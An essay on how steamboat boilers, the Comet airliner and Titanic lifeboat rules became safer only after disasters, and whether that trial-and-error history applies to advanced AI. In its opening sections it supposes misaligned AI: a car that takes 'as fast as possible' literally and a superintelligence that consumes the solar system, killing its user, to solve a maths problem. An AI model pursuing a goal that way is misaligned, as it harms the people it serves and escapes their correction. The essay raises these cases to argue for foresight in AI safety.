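# Technologies adopted before their safety was understood, and what they suggest for advanced AI

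## The claim that societies learn from early failures

Learning from failure means making a technology safer by finding out why it failed and changing its design, its use or the rules around it. Much of the safety that people in rich countries take for granted came about this way. Manufacturers sold cars for decades before most of them had seat belts, factories ran steam boilers before there were codes for building them, and chemists sold medicines before the law required proof that they were safe. The safeguards came after injuries and deaths, and addressed their causes. People who disagree about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often also disagree about this history, and about whether it is a reason to expect AI to become safer in the same way.

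### The case for trial and error

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made the optimistic case in *The risks of AI are real but manageable* (July 2023). He recalled that the first car crash came soon after the first cars, and that people responded with speed limits, safety standards, driving licences and laws against drunk driving rather than a ban. He compared AI in 2023 to cars before speed limits and seat belts, and wrote that the best reason to think people can manage its risks is that "we have done it before".

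The argument behind these examples is that nobody can list in advance every way a new machine will fail, because it will meet users, weather and combinations of faults its designers never pictured. Use reveals those failures. Most have recurring causes, so once engineers understand an accident well, they can remove the same hazard from every other copy of the machine. The damage from any single accident is small compared with the technology's benefits. A society that had waited for proof of safety before letting anyone drive would have had no cars, and would also have missed the many safety lessons that come only from driving.

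Gates added that the public adapts too. Most email users eventually learned to distrust messages from a supposed Nigerian prince asking for their bank details, and he expected them to grow similarly wary of deepfakes (fabricated audio and video). AI tools can also help defenders detect fakes or find software flaws before criminals do. He expected a long back-and-forth between attackers and defenders, and did not expect the defence to be perfect. He therefore opposed a temporary halt to new developments in AI, arguing that criminals would carry on regardless.

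Gates had a financial stake in AI because he still owned part of Microsoft, one of the biggest investors in the AI developer OpenAI, as Henshall (2023) pointed out in *Why Bill Gates Isn't Too Worried About the Risks of AI*. More important for the argument, his essay discussed only present and near-term risks and expressly set aside what would happen if a "super AI" formed its own goals. Earlier that year, Henshall noted, Gates had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. His essay is therefore about scams, cyberattacks, lost jobs, biased software and cheating in schools, and readers who take it as reassurance about everything AI might become are reading more into it than he wrote.

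### When one mistake is too many

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts that societies have learned from early failures with some technologies. In *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us* (2017), an essay for the American public radio broadcaster NHPR, he wrote that people invented the fire extinguisher after getting into trouble with fire, and the seat belt after getting into trouble with cars. But he called this method "an awful strategy" for nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI, because people have to get those right the first time.

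Superintelligence here means an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science, strategy and the design of new AI systems. The term describes a level of ability and doesn't specify the system's goals.

That second matter is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Tegmark illustrates the difficulty with a passenger who asks a self-driving car to get him to the airport as fast as possible. The car takes the request literally, and he arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters.

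A car passenger can complain, and the manufacturer can change the software. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a case where nobody is left to complain. People ask a superintelligent system to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The scenario is exaggerated, and Bostrom offered it as an example of how a mistaken goal could do harm, not as a forecast. It illustrates what he meant by an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) distinguishes such outcomes from global disasters that are "endurable". A Nazi-style regime that ruled for a decade would be horrible but endurable in this sense, because humanity could eventually recover.

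Bostrom wrote that human attitudes to danger took shape through long experience with wild animals, poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics, world wars and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal. Disasters of these kinds happened many times, and each left survivors who could change their ways, but an existential catastrophe would leave no one able to do so. Seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience is therefore "unworkable" for this class of risk. Avoiding such a catastrophe takes foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong. Bostrom expected both to be scarce, because people find it hard to take seriously a kind of disaster they have never seen, and because everyone on Earth shares the benefit of preventing one, which gives each country or company a reason to leave the cost to others.

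Tegmark's own remedy is what he calls safety engineering. He told VentureBeat that as technology grows more powerful it reaches "a threshold where it's not OK to make mistakes", and he held up the Apollo 11 moon mission as the model because NASA had worked through everything that could go wrong before the launch. Foresight did much to make Apollo safe, but NASA also learned from a fatal accident, which the programme survived. In January 1967 three astronauts died in a cabin fire during a launch rehearsal for the first crewed Apollo flight, and NASA redesigned the hatch and much of the cabin as a result.

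Bostrom also thought experience could be of some use. He noted that smaller meteor impacts help researchers estimate the chance of a large one, but he saw no such precedent for most of the serious existential risks. Much of the disagreement over AI is about whether the failures people can survive have the same causes as one they could not survive.

### Five steps, and what each one needs

When societies have learned from a technology's failures, they have gone through five steps: they used the technology, saw it fail, found the cause, made a new rule, and kept the rule. The household fuse is a small example.

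A fuse is a short, thin piece of metal that carries all the current in a circuit. Current heats a wire at a rate of I²R, where I is the current and R is the wire's resistance, so doubling the current through a cable in the wall quadruples the heat. If a household keeps plugging in appliances, the cable can get hot enough to set the wall on fire. A fuse prevents this by melting before the cable gets that hot, which cuts off the current and turns off the lights.

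People learn from using a technology only if it has many separate users and the harm from each failure stays local. A thousand houses wired for electricity are a thousand trials under different conditions, and a fire in one leaves nearly all the others standing.

The failure also has to be visible, meaning the harm appears soon and close to its source. Smoke comes out of the wall an hour after someone switches on a third heater. If the wiring had instead made people ill thirty years later, few would have suspected it. The time between exposure to a hazard and the resulting harm is called latency, and a long latency can stop the learning process at this point.

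To find the cause of a failure, investigators need surviving evidence and the skill to interpret it, and they must be free to publish what they find. An electrician can learn a lot about a house fire from a charred cable, and anyone who doubts the explanation can test it by overloading another cable on a workbench. The test is useful largely because copper behaves the same way on a workbench as it does in a house.

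A new rule needs an affordable remedy and somebody with the power to insist on it. Cars were a harder case than fuses, which are cheap and directly benefit the householder. According to Streetsblog's *The U.S. Made Cars Safer* (2015), American carmakers in the middle of the twentieth century were hostile even to padded dashboards and collapsible steering columns, because fitting them would have been close to admitting that driving is dangerous. Public demand for safer cars came with *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book by the campaigner Ralph Nader. Streetsblog is an advocacy site and tells the story in a few lines, but its account corrects the impression left by Gates's summary, because it shows that the rules followed the crashes only after a fight that supporters of safer cars could have lost.

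Keeping the rule is the step people most easily forget. When a fuse blows, a householder may replace it with a coin or thick wire. The lights come back on and nothing looks different, but the circuit is no longer protected. Somebody has to inspect the fuse box and remember what the fuse is for, and remembering gets harder as fires become rare.

An example with invented numbers shows why repetition matters. Suppose that after any accident there is an 80 percent chance that people notice what happened, and the same chance of success at each later step: finding the cause, making a rule and keeping it. The probability of completing all four steps is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. That is good enough for house wiring, because there will be more fires to learn from. Over five accidents, the probability that at least one leads to a lasting remedy is about 93 percent. (This treats the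 accidents as independent, which is generous, since the carmakers' reluctance carried over from one crash to the next.) A society that gets only one accident has a 41 percent chance. If that accident is also an irreversible failure, meaning that nobody can repair its main damage whatever they learn from it, even a perfect investigation and a perfect rule would not undo that damage.

### What a historical analogy can support

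Gates argued by analogy from cars, personal computers and the internet to AI. Someone who argues this way identifies a feature that helped cause the outcome in the old case, finds it in the new case, and concludes that a similar outcome is likely. Whether the argument succeeds depends on three things.

A comparison between two cases is useful only if they share the cause of the outcome. Cars became safer because crashes were frequent, limited in extent and open to investigation, and because governments could compel manufacturers to act. Deepfake fraud is much like car crashes in that it has many victims, each loses a limited sum, most of them find out, and banks and police can study how it was done, so the comparison is fairly good for that risk. A superintelligent system with the wrong aims may have little in common with cars beyond being a new technology, and newness was not what made cars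 safer.

The cases must also be chosen without regard to how they turned out. Gates chose technologies that he already knew had turned out well, and a pessimist could compile an equally impressive list of failures. The sinking of the Titanic is the stock example of a disaster that led to better rules, but one example doesn't show how many other disasters led to none. A fair sample would need a selection criterion set before anyone looked at the outcomes. Broader versions of the claim have the same weakness. UNIAN's Ukrainian news report *Білл Гейтс назвав три головні загрози штучного інтелекту* describes the view of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that people have often feared new technologies and that progress nonetheless brought greater wealth and better health. That is hard to deny as a statement about the average, but it reveals little about the worst case, since wealth and health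 also rose during the decades in which two governments built enough nuclear weapons to threaten civilisation.

Nuclear weapons illustrate one form of this error, survivorship bias, which means judging a risk only from cases that lasted long enough for someone to observe them. Gates credited the nuclear non-proliferation regime with preventing the all-out war that his generation feared, and he may be right. But Bostrom repeated a report that President Kennedy once put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union between one in three and even. At even odds, war would be avoided about half the time, so its absence is weak evidence that the risk was low. When the danger is extinction, the bias is complete, because everyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, however slim its chances were. Bostrom concluded that past survival is poor evidence of resilience, but warned that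 the theory behind such reasoning is unsettled. A nuclear war would probably have left some people alive to look back on it, so its absence is still some evidence that the risk was lower.

Finally, the known differences between AI and earlier technologies matter only if they weaken one of the five steps. The most telling evidence here is Gates's own change of mind. In 2023 he expected AI to change work about as much as the personal computer had, and less than the Industrial Revolution. By August 2026, when Gates (2026) called for planning to start at once in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, he thought the comparison with earlier technological revolutions no longer held. Fried (2026) explains in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* that, in Gates's view, earlier changes took generations and eventually created new work that required human thought, whereas AI can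 do the thinking as well. The move from farms to offices was slow, but Gates expected law, customer service, software and manufacturing to feel the effects of AI within about a decade, according to Hindustan Times' *Three Takeaways From Bill Gates’s 5,784-Word Warning on AI*.

He told Fried that on the current course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome". He had argued against a temporary halt, but now wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, though he did not expect one. He has also called AI "by far the most dangerous technology ever invented", as Business Today's *AI could unleash 20 years of disruption* reported, and said that responsibility for safety has to pass to governments once several companies compete.

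Gates's change of mind doesn't prove anything about how AI will turn out, and he has been an investor and commentator in this debate, not a neutral judge. His reasons are more interesting than his conclusion. Fried lists control of AI systems among the dangers Gates now sees flashing yellow or red, but most of his case concerns jobs, cyberattacks and misuse, the same near-term, survivable risks he had compared to those of cars three years earlier. He came to give more weight to the difference in speed. Investigators need time to find a cause, and legislators need time to agree on a rule. If a technology spreads through whole industries in the meantime, this process can fall behind even when people could recover from each failure.

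## How a technology comes into use before its dangers are known

Technologies often spread before anyone has found their worst faults, and by the time the faults are clear, the technology may be hard to change. David Collingridge's book *The social control of technology* (1980) is about this problem, which he called the dilemma of control.

The Collingridge dilemma is that while a technology is young, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma*, 2016), and once the need is obvious, change has become slow, difficult and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the need is hard to foresee because young technologies keep changing form, and many of their effects appear only after people have built them in quantity and fitted them into daily life. Collingridge attributed the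 later difficulty of change to competition, long lead times, scale and the positions people had already committed to. For instance, a company that gives up a profitable process on its own loses business to its rivals.

Collingridge advised people who have to decide in ignorance to prefer choices they can reverse, correct or adapt, so that they can still control the technology when its effects appear. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. For example, a town that heats its houses with separate boilers can replace them one at a time, while a single plant with pipes to every house may save fuel but commits the town for longer. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. Keeping it open costs money, in this case for the extra fuel, and nobody can calculate exactly how much to spend on protection against a fault that nobody has yet imagined.

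The dilemma concerns timing and doesn't explain why people missed or ignored a particular danger. That can happen in at least three ways. Sometimes the science is missing, so engineers can watch a machine fail and still not know why. Sometimes the makers test the machine carefully, but the tests mislead them. And sometimes people know about the danger, but those who profit from the technology leave others to bear the harm, as happened with leaded petrol and asbestos. With American steamboats, the science was missing and those who profited also left others to bear the harm. The de Havilland Comet, a British jet airliner, went into service after tests that misled its makers.

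### Boilers on the western rivers

In the early nineteenth century, steamboats became the main way to travel on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries. Their high-pressure engines were crude, but they suited a region with plenty of fuel and little capital or skilled labour, as Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) explain in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*. A typical boat came to have as many as seven boilers, each an iron cylinder about 32 feet long with walls a quarter of an inch thick and a fire at one end. The boilers sometimes burst, and one historian estimates that explosions on American steamboats killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848.

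In 1824 the steamboat Aetna exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, and members of the US House of Representatives discussed a resolution to ban high-pressure engines from steamboats. The session was nearly over and they had almost no information about engines or boilers, so the resolution failed, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. That may have been fortunate, because a congressional report of 1832, cited by Langlois and colleagues, found that low-pressure boilers, most of them on the east coast, had injured more people than high-pressure ones. The comparison is rough, since it doesn't allow for how many boats of each kind were running. A ban would have been least disruptive in 1824, when there were few boats, but nobody then knew enough to say whether it was the right ban.

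People had many theories about why boilers burst. One held that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. Another held that a boiler low on water filled with very hot, dry steam, and that when the engineer pumped in fresh water, it flashed into steam all at once and burst the boiler. Rivermen knew from experience that low water often preceded an explosion, but an engineer who believed the flash theory had a reason not to add water when it ran low.

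In 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House of Representatives told the Treasury Secretary to investigate, and he paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a society for mechanics and inventors in Philadelphia. Historians regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tested theories of why boilers exploded, and blew up boilers in a quarry outside the city. The team found that water did not split into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. Pumping water into hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, and pumping in more water lowered it further. They also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

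That last result explained the link with low water. Boiling water keeps the iron around it fairly cool. When the water level drops, the fire heats bare metal, which softens until it can no longer hold the ordinary pressure of the steam. The investigators also criticised the gauge cocks, which were taps at different heights on the boiler. Engineers found the water level by opening them to see whether water or steam came out. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, an online discussion on a forum for mariners, points out that water under high pressure flashes into steam as it leaves the tap, so telling the two apart takes experience. The Franklin Institute preferred a glass tube in which the engineer could see the water.

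Steamboat boilers exploded partly because the science was missing and partly because of how the boats were built and run. On most boats the pump that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat stopped. Captains kept the fires burning at landings anyway, because it took time to raise steam again. The water boiled away without being replaced, and most explosions happened at or near a dock. Owners benefited from the time saved at each stop, while much of the risk fell on passengers, who could not judge it. Owners also hired engineers who had apprenticed for as little as three months. Owners did care about explosions, since a burst boiler could destroy the boat and a captain who owned a share in it was usually on deck, but losing a boat was a smaller loss than the lives of everyone aboard.

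A bill of 1832 would have required inspections and a proper water supply for boilers while a boat was stopped. This was close to the right remedy, but the bill failed. In April 1838 the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. After the steamer Pulaski was also lost, a diarist quoted by Brockmann wrote that Congress must legislate "or nobody's life will be safe who travels". Congress passed the first federal safety law that year. It called for inspectors and skilled engineers, but it set no test that a boiler had to pass and did not define what made an engineer skilled. Langlois and colleagues call its inspections "toothless". The Franklin Institute's findings had not reached many engine rooms either, because the separate printing of its report ran to only 500 copies. In 1849 the Patent Office issued a new report with long extracts from the old one, and the government printed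 10,000 copies.

The law of 1852 was stronger. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how it created a federal inspection service, reformed the engineers' profession and introduced new safety devices. Inspectors had to examine every passenger steamer at least once a year and give its boilers a hydrostatic test, filling them with water and pumping up the pressure. A correspondent of Scientific American recalled that disasters were "constantly on the increase" before the law, including three explosions in one week that killed more than two hundred people, and that there were comparatively few afterwards.

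Langlois and colleagues compiled figures for the western rivers that can be used to check his memory. The totals below are their yearly rates multiplied by their traffic estimates. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1833–1837 (before the first law) | 45 | 437 | 22.0 |
| 1839–1843 (after the first law) | 39 | 316 | 8.1 |
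| 1847–1851 (before the second law) | 68 | 817 | 10.5 |
| 1853–1857 (after the second law) | 29 | 232 | 1.9 |
| 1858–1860 (three years) | 18 | 346 | 4.2 |

The correspondent was right that more people were dying. Deaths nearly doubled between the mid-1830s and the years around 1850, but traffic roughly quadrupled, so the risk to each traveller halved. By the late 1840s the steamboat death rate per mile was about the same as for American cars a century later, although the car figures count vehicle-miles and the steamboat figures leave out fires and collisions with sunken trees.

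Historians disagree about how to interpret this record. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), John G. Burke presented it as the failure of an unregulated system. He argued that mounting deaths and the efforts of scientists and engineers gradually weakened the belief that owners' self-interest was enough to protect the public. Langlois and colleagues reply that travel was already getting safer, mostly because of small improvements by boilermakers and engineers. They argue that the 1852 law had a dramatic initial effect but that the 1838 law had none.

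The table supports parts of both accounts. Deaths per mile fell by almost two-thirds around 1838, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit a law that probably did very little. There is better evidence that the 1852 law helped, because explosions fell by more than half while traffic grew by about 60 percent. But in the years just before it, many boats had acquired stronger boiler heads and the "doctor" pump, a separate pump that kept feeding the boilers at a landing, and these would have saved lives without the law. Langlois and colleagues, for their part, overstate how steady the earlier progress was, since the death rate stopped falling during the 1840s. They suggest that boats with fewer owners were better supervised, but the share of boats with five or more owners rose between 1830 and 1840, the decade when safety improved most. After 1857, explosions per mile stayed about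 as rare as before but each one killed more people, so the rise in the death rate doesn't point to a lapse in the rules.

By 1852 people were travelling forty times as many miles on these rivers as in 1825, and nobody could have got rid of the high-pressure engine. But owners could make a boat safer without replacing its engine, by adding a new pump, a better gauge and a trained engineer. How hard a technology is to change once it is widely used, which is the second half of the control dilemma, depends on which part of it is dangerous. The dangerous parts of the steamboat were fairly cheap to change, though it took 28 years from the first debate in Congress to agree to change them.

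### The Comet's pressure cabin

De Havilland's engineers knew they were taking a risk with the Comet, a new kind of aircraft, and they tested it harder than the rules required. It was designed to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to be pressurised for passengers to breathe. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) gives the difference in pressure between the inside and outside of the cabin as 8¼ pounds per square inch, about 50% greater than in other aircraft. De Havilland built two test sections of the cabin and pumped them up to twice this working pressure, and neither burst.

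Metal that can carry a steady load may crack under a smaller one that is repeatedly applied and removed, a weakness called fatigue. A pressure cabin goes through one such cycle on every flight. Engineers had long known about fatigue, and Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* dates the first article on it to 1837. But de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which set the technical standards for British civil aircraft, both believed that a cabin that had survived twice its working pressure would not fail from fatigue in service.

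Airlines began to carry passengers in Comets in May 1952. At about that time specialists started to doubt whether strength tests were enough, and in 1953 de Havilland went back to the front test section of the cabin and applied the working pressure repeatedly. By September the section had withstood about 18,000 applications, and then the skin failed at the corner of a window. The company found this reassuring because the planned life of the aircraft was 10,000 flights, and no Comet in service had made more than about 800 pressurised flights when the tests began.

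On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), stopped its Comet services, and a committee drawn from its engineers, the manufacturer de Havilland and the Air Registration Board reviewed the possible causes. The committee considered fire the most likely. It also considered fatigue, but mainly in the wings, because 18,000 cycles of pressure testing seemed to have ruled it out in the cabin. De Havilland modified the aircraft to address every cause the committee could imagine, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet, G-ALYY, crashed near Naples, killing all 21 people on board.

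Both aircraft had broken up towards the end of their climb from Rome. Because the accidents were so alike, and the modifications had ruled out so many other explanations, investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, looked at the cabin again. They took a third Comet, G-ALYU, which had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and put its whole cabin in a tank of water. Then they repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin and let it out, to imitate flights. They used water because it barely compresses, so a failing cabin only splits. A cabin pressurised with air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The cabin split at a window corner after the equivalent of 1,830 more flights.

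| Cabin | Highest earlier test pressure | Pressurisations at failure |
|---|---|---|
| Front test section, 1953 | Twice working pressure | About 18,000 |
| G-ALYU, in the tank | One and a third times | 3,060 |
| G-ALYP, near Elba | One and a third times | 1,290 |
| G-ALYY, near Naples | One and a third times | 900 |

The test section had lasted twenty times as long as the aircraft lost near Naples. Part of the explanation is in the middle column. Stress, the force on each square inch of metal, is concentrated at the corners of openings such as windows. The investigators estimated from measurements on G-ALYU that the stress at the edge of a window corner was about 43,000 pounds per square inch in normal flight. The strength test doubled the pressure, which should have doubled the stress to about 86,000. The alloy breaks at about 65,000, so by this arithmetic the section should have torn open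 during the test.

The strength test protected the cabin section against fatigue, because the alloy stretches before it breaks. At high pressure, small areas at the window corners stretched permanently and passed some of their load to the metal around them. The rest of the skin stretched only elastically, so when the pressure came off it sprang back to its original size and squeezed the stretched areas, which were now slightly too big for their places. Later pressurisations had to overcome this squeeze before they could pull the corners apart. This lowered the highest stress at the corners, and metal lasts for many more cycles when the highest stress is lower. De Havilland then used the same section to find out how long an ordinary cabin would last, so the test overestimated the cabin's life.

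The company's chief structural engineer told the inquiry that he had known of this possibility in 1953 but had thought the margin was so large that it didn't matter. The court accepted that as reasonable by the standards of the time. It also considered the overloading only a partial explanation. Each test section needed a stiff bulkhead to close its open end, and the one in the front section was close enough to the windows to change the stresses around them. Supposedly identical structures also vary, and at high stress the longest-lived may survive at least nine times as many cycles as the shortest-lived. But even if de Havilland had happened to test the strongest cabin it would ever make, a ninefold spread would still have let the weakest reach 2,000 flights. Neither of the lost aircraft got that far, so an unusually strong test specimen is unlikely to account for the whole difference between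 test and service.

The court concluded that fatigue had burst the cabin of G-ALYP because the stress around its windows and other openings was too high for a long life. In August 1954 a fishing boat had recovered the piece of cabin roof where the break began, and the metal showed signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole at the corner of an aerial window. The investigators had too little wreckage to be sure about the Naples accident, but the same explanation fitted. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, thought it improbable that two aircraft would fail so early if 3,000 flights was a fair average, though he could not suggest another cause. The court blamed no one and found that de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice.

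The Comet's square windows, which popular accounts often blame, did concentrate stress. But the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* describes later tests on a version with rounded windows, in which cracks started at the rivet holes instead. De Havilland lowered the stress generally by thickening the skin as well as redesigning the openings. The Air Registration Board decided to require two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and the other for fatigue tests. By 1956 the British rules expressly required a fatigue test on a complete cabin not already used for strength tests.

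The Comet was easier to correct than the steamboat. There were few Comets, a single authority certified them all, and the government withdrew the certificate four days after the second crash. BOAC had signed a contract for the aircraft in January 1947, two and a half years before the first one flew, but it could still fly its passengers in older aircraft.

### What people could have learned without the accidents

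De Havilland could have found the weakness before any passenger boarded a Comet. The tank test at Farnborough began in early June 1954, and the cabin split later that month. A complete, unused cabin tested in a similar tank in 1951 would probably have cracked well before its planned 10,000 flights. A cheaper experiment might have given enough warning. The company was already testing panels about three feet square, each with a window, and it could have overloaded one of two identical panels, then counted how many cycles each survived.

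Nobody did this because nobody thought the question was open. After the first crash, some of the best-informed people in British aviation, who had the results of an 18,000-cycle test, looked for the cause and put the aircraft back in service. They didn't know where to look until after a second crash. Service also exposed the cabin to conditions that the tank could not reproduce, such as engine vibration and the loads of take-off and landing. One of the investigators estimated that 3,060 flights in the tank were equivalent to only about 2,500 in the air.

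People on the western rivers learned from experience that boilers burst at landings and that half-trained engineers were running them, but not why a boiler with too little water exploded. Bache's team found the reason through experiments in a laboratory and a quarry, with no passengers at risk. Congress could have paid for the same experiments in 1824, but earlier science might not have saved many lives by itself. By Langlois and colleagues' figures, boiler explosions killed about 2,500 people there from 1825 to 1852. Roughly four in five of them died after 1836, by which time the team had published its explanation.

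## Ship safety before and after the Titanic

Steamships had been carrying passengers across the Atlantic for more than seventy years when the Titanic struck an iceberg on its maiden voyage, late on 14 April 1912. It sank two hours and forty minutes later, and about 1,500 of the roughly 2,200 people aboard died. The lifeboats had room for 1,178, which was more than British law required. Unlike the Comet, the Titanic was a larger version of a familiar machine, and British officials had been warning since 1886 that ships carried too few lifeboats.

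### A table that stopped at 10,000 tons

Lord Mersey, the judge who led the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry into the disaster, traced the history of the lifeboat rule in its chapter *Board of Trade's Administration*. Under an act of 1855, an emigrant ship never needed boats for more than 216 people, however many it carried. In 1886 a committee of officials at the Board of Trade, the department responsible for merchant shipping, pointed out that a ship could therefore sail with 1,200 people and boats for 216 of them. They wanted the law to require twice as many boats, and owners to make up the remaining shortfall with rafts and collapsible boats. In 1887 a committee of MPs accepted that many ships could not carry enough ordinary boats for everyone, or enough sailors to man them in bad weather. But accidents probably happened as often in moderate weather, so the MPs recommended that the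 law require whatever boats and other gear would best provide for everyone in those conditions.

The Board responded with a table, in force from June 1894, that set the number of boats by a ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume. The number rose with tonnage up to the last row, which covered ships of "10,000 and upwards". These had to carry at least 16 boats, with a total volume of 5,500 cubic feet, under davits, the small cranes that lower boats to the water. If an emigrant ship's boats could not hold everyone aboard, it also had to carry extra boats or rafts with three-quarters of that volume. The Titanic therefore needed 5,500 + 4,125 = 9,625 cubic feet, or room for 962 people at 10 cubic feet each.

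In 1894 the largest emigrant steamer afloat, the Lucania, measured 12,952 tons, so the highest tonnage class in the lifeboat rules suited the ships of the day fairly well. The Titanic measured 46,328 tons and fell in the same class. Its owner, the White Star Line, gave it 16 boats on davits and four collapsible ones, with 22 percent more room than the law required. If the ship had carried the 3,547 people it was legally allowed, two in three would have had no seat in a lifeboat.

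Officials had let the table fall behind once before. The Board's former nautical adviser explained in the inquiry's *Testimony of Sir Alfred Chalmers* that until 1890 the last row was for ships of "1,500 tons and upwards", and an 8,000-ton ship needed boats for only 216 people. The revision added rows for larger ships but still set requirements by tonnage. A rule based on the number of people aboard would have kept up with bigger ships without any revision.

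The shortage of lifeboats therefore arose mostly because ships had outgrown an old rule. The Titanic's size and its radio, however, were new kinds of risk to manage. Before the Titanic and its sister ship Olympic, the largest liners had measured about 31,000 tons, and passenger ships had carried radio for only about ten years. Nobody had much experience of relying on either ships this large or radio in an emergency.

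### Why officials left the table alone

Chalmers had reviewed the table several times and advised against extending it. He considered the Atlantic passenger trade the safest mode of travel and thought a government department should not impose new rules on it while its record was clean. Newer ships were stronger and had better watertight compartments. The companies had agreed on fixed routes that reduced the danger from collisions, ice and fog, and their ships could call for help by wireless telegraph. He believed that a crew could not handle many more than 16 boats quickly, and that the extra sailors needed for them would have no work during the crossing. Owners were also already fitting more boats than the law required.

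Historians in 99% Invisible's *The Titanic's Best Lifeboat* say that builders wanted the ship to be its own lifeboat. After an accident it would float for hours, another ship in the same lane would pick up its radio call, and the boats would ferry passengers across in several trips. Something like this happened in 1909, when the White Star liner Republic sank the day after a collision in fog. *Crew and passenger deaths from vessel accidents in United Kingdom passenger ships* (Carter, Williams and Roberts, 2019) records six deaths and more than 1,500 people rescued. Molony (2023) writes that by 1912 people assumed wireless could summon a flotilla in any emergency.

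Lifeboats had a worse reputation. When the small steamer Clallam got into trouble off British Columbia, the men put the women and children into its three boats, and all of them died. Rescuers saved most of the men who had stayed on the ship.

Mersey saw "much force" in Chalmers's explanation but did not think it justified leaving the table alone for 18 years. The weakest part of the explanation was its reliance on the clean safety record. White Star had carried 2,179,591 passengers from 1901 to 1911 and lost two lives, according to a press cable in the National Library of New Zealand's *Titanic Inquiry*, or fewer than one death per million passengers. The 818 passengers who died on the Titanic raised the rate to about one in 2,700. When most deaths come from a few enormous accidents, ten good years are weak evidence about the risk. Chalmers also looked at only one trade, which left out the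 Waratah, a British liner that disappeared off South Africa in 1909 on its second voyage with 211 people aboard.

The safeguards also depended on one another. A ship can manage with few lifeboats only if it floats until help arrives, and help comes only if someone hears its distress call. The Titanic could float with its first four compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five. The Californian was close enough to help, but its radio operator had gone to bed, and no rule required a round-the-clock radio watch.

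By then the Board had begun to revise the table, after questions in Parliament about the Olympic. In February 1911 its principal ship surveyor drafted a scale that would have required lifeboats for nearly 2,500 people on the Titanic, although a discount for good watertight compartments could have cut this to 1,750. An advisory committee that included shipowners proposed much less. Its *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee* would have let a ship of the Titanic's size with efficient compartments and a radio carry lifeboats for only 830 people, 348 fewer than the Titanic's boats could hold.

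One member who signed, the ship designer Alexander Carlisle, told the inquiry that he did not approve of the number of boats and found it difficult to explain his signature. He thought the Titanic should have had 48 boats, according to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand. The Board did not accept the committee's figures and asked for a more thorough revision. Its letter is dated 16 April 1912, the day after the ship sank, though Mersey was satisfied that officials had started preparing it some days earlier.

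Shipowners and officials had been waiting for each other to act. A witness told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that the owners were "entirely waiting to see what the Board of Trade would require". Chalmers, a Board official, had not pressed for stricter rules because owners were already doing more than the Board required.

The disaster did not change Chalmers's mind. In *Testimony of Sir Alfred Chalmers, cont*, he said the sinking held no lessons because it was extraordinary, and his department guarded against ordinary occurrences. He thought fewer boats might have saved as many people, because the officers would have taken more care to fill them.

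### What more boats could have done

Chalmers admitted that he did not know the circumstances of the sinking, but he was right that seats were not the only shortage, because the crew also ran out of time. *Titanic Lifeboat Occupancy Totals* (Wormstedt and Fitch, 2011) uses testimony, press accounts and photographs to work out when each boat left and how many people were in it. The crew lowered the first boat at about 12:40, an hour after the collision, and the eighteenth shortly after 2:00, an average of one every five minutes. The ship sank at 2:20.

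Researchers still disagree about the order and launch times of several lifeboats, as Fitch, Layton and Wormstedt (2026) explain in *Titanic The Lifeboat Launching Sequence*. But the main rival timeline matches theirs for the first boat and the last ones, so the dispute does not affect the average.

Seating everyone aboard would have taken 34 full-size boats, each with room for 65. At one boat every five minutes, the crew would have needed two hours and 45 minutes to launch them, slightly longer than the ship stayed afloat. They would have had to start at the moment of the collision, before anyone knew the ship was sinking, and fill every boat. More davits and a well-drilled crew could have shortened this time. Mike Brady, a maritime history researcher who spoke to 99% Invisible, thinks there were enough sailors that night but not enough time to launch anything like 40 or 50 boats.

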